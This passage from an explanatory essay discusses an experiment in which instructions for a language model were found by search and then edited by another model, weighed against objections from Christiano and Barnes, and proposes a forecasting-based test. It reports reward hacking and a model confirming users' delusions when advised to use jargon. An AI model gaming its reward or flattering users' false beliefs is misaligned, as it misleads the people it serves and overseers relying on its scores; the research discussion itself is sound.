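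Biddulph and Carroll then had a language model delete the objectionable parts. Hacking generally fell, as did the flawed reward, and performance on what the researchers wanted rose. This editing partly replaces the human prior, but it happens after the search instead of guiding it.

The experiment also supports some of the objections. In two of the three settings, no instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did, a shortfall that Christiano and Barnes feared. Some harmless-looking phrases had effects that a reader could easily miss. Advice to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" tended to make the model confirm users' delusions, even after the editor had deleted the main description of the trick. Judging such a text by how plausible it looks would therefore not be enough if a language model is using it. When the model already hacked without being told to, the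 instructions didn't necessarily mention hacking.

None of this tests whether success carries over to questions that nobody can check, because the researchers could measure true performance in every setting. A closer test would use questions whose answers exist but stay hidden until the end, and which differ in kind from the known ones. In Christiano's forecasting example, researchers could search for z using questions settled before 2025, have people apply it to questions settled since then, and compare their accuracy with that of a network trained directly on the same data. The network and the models used in the search would need to be trained only on text from before 2025, because later text might contain the answers.
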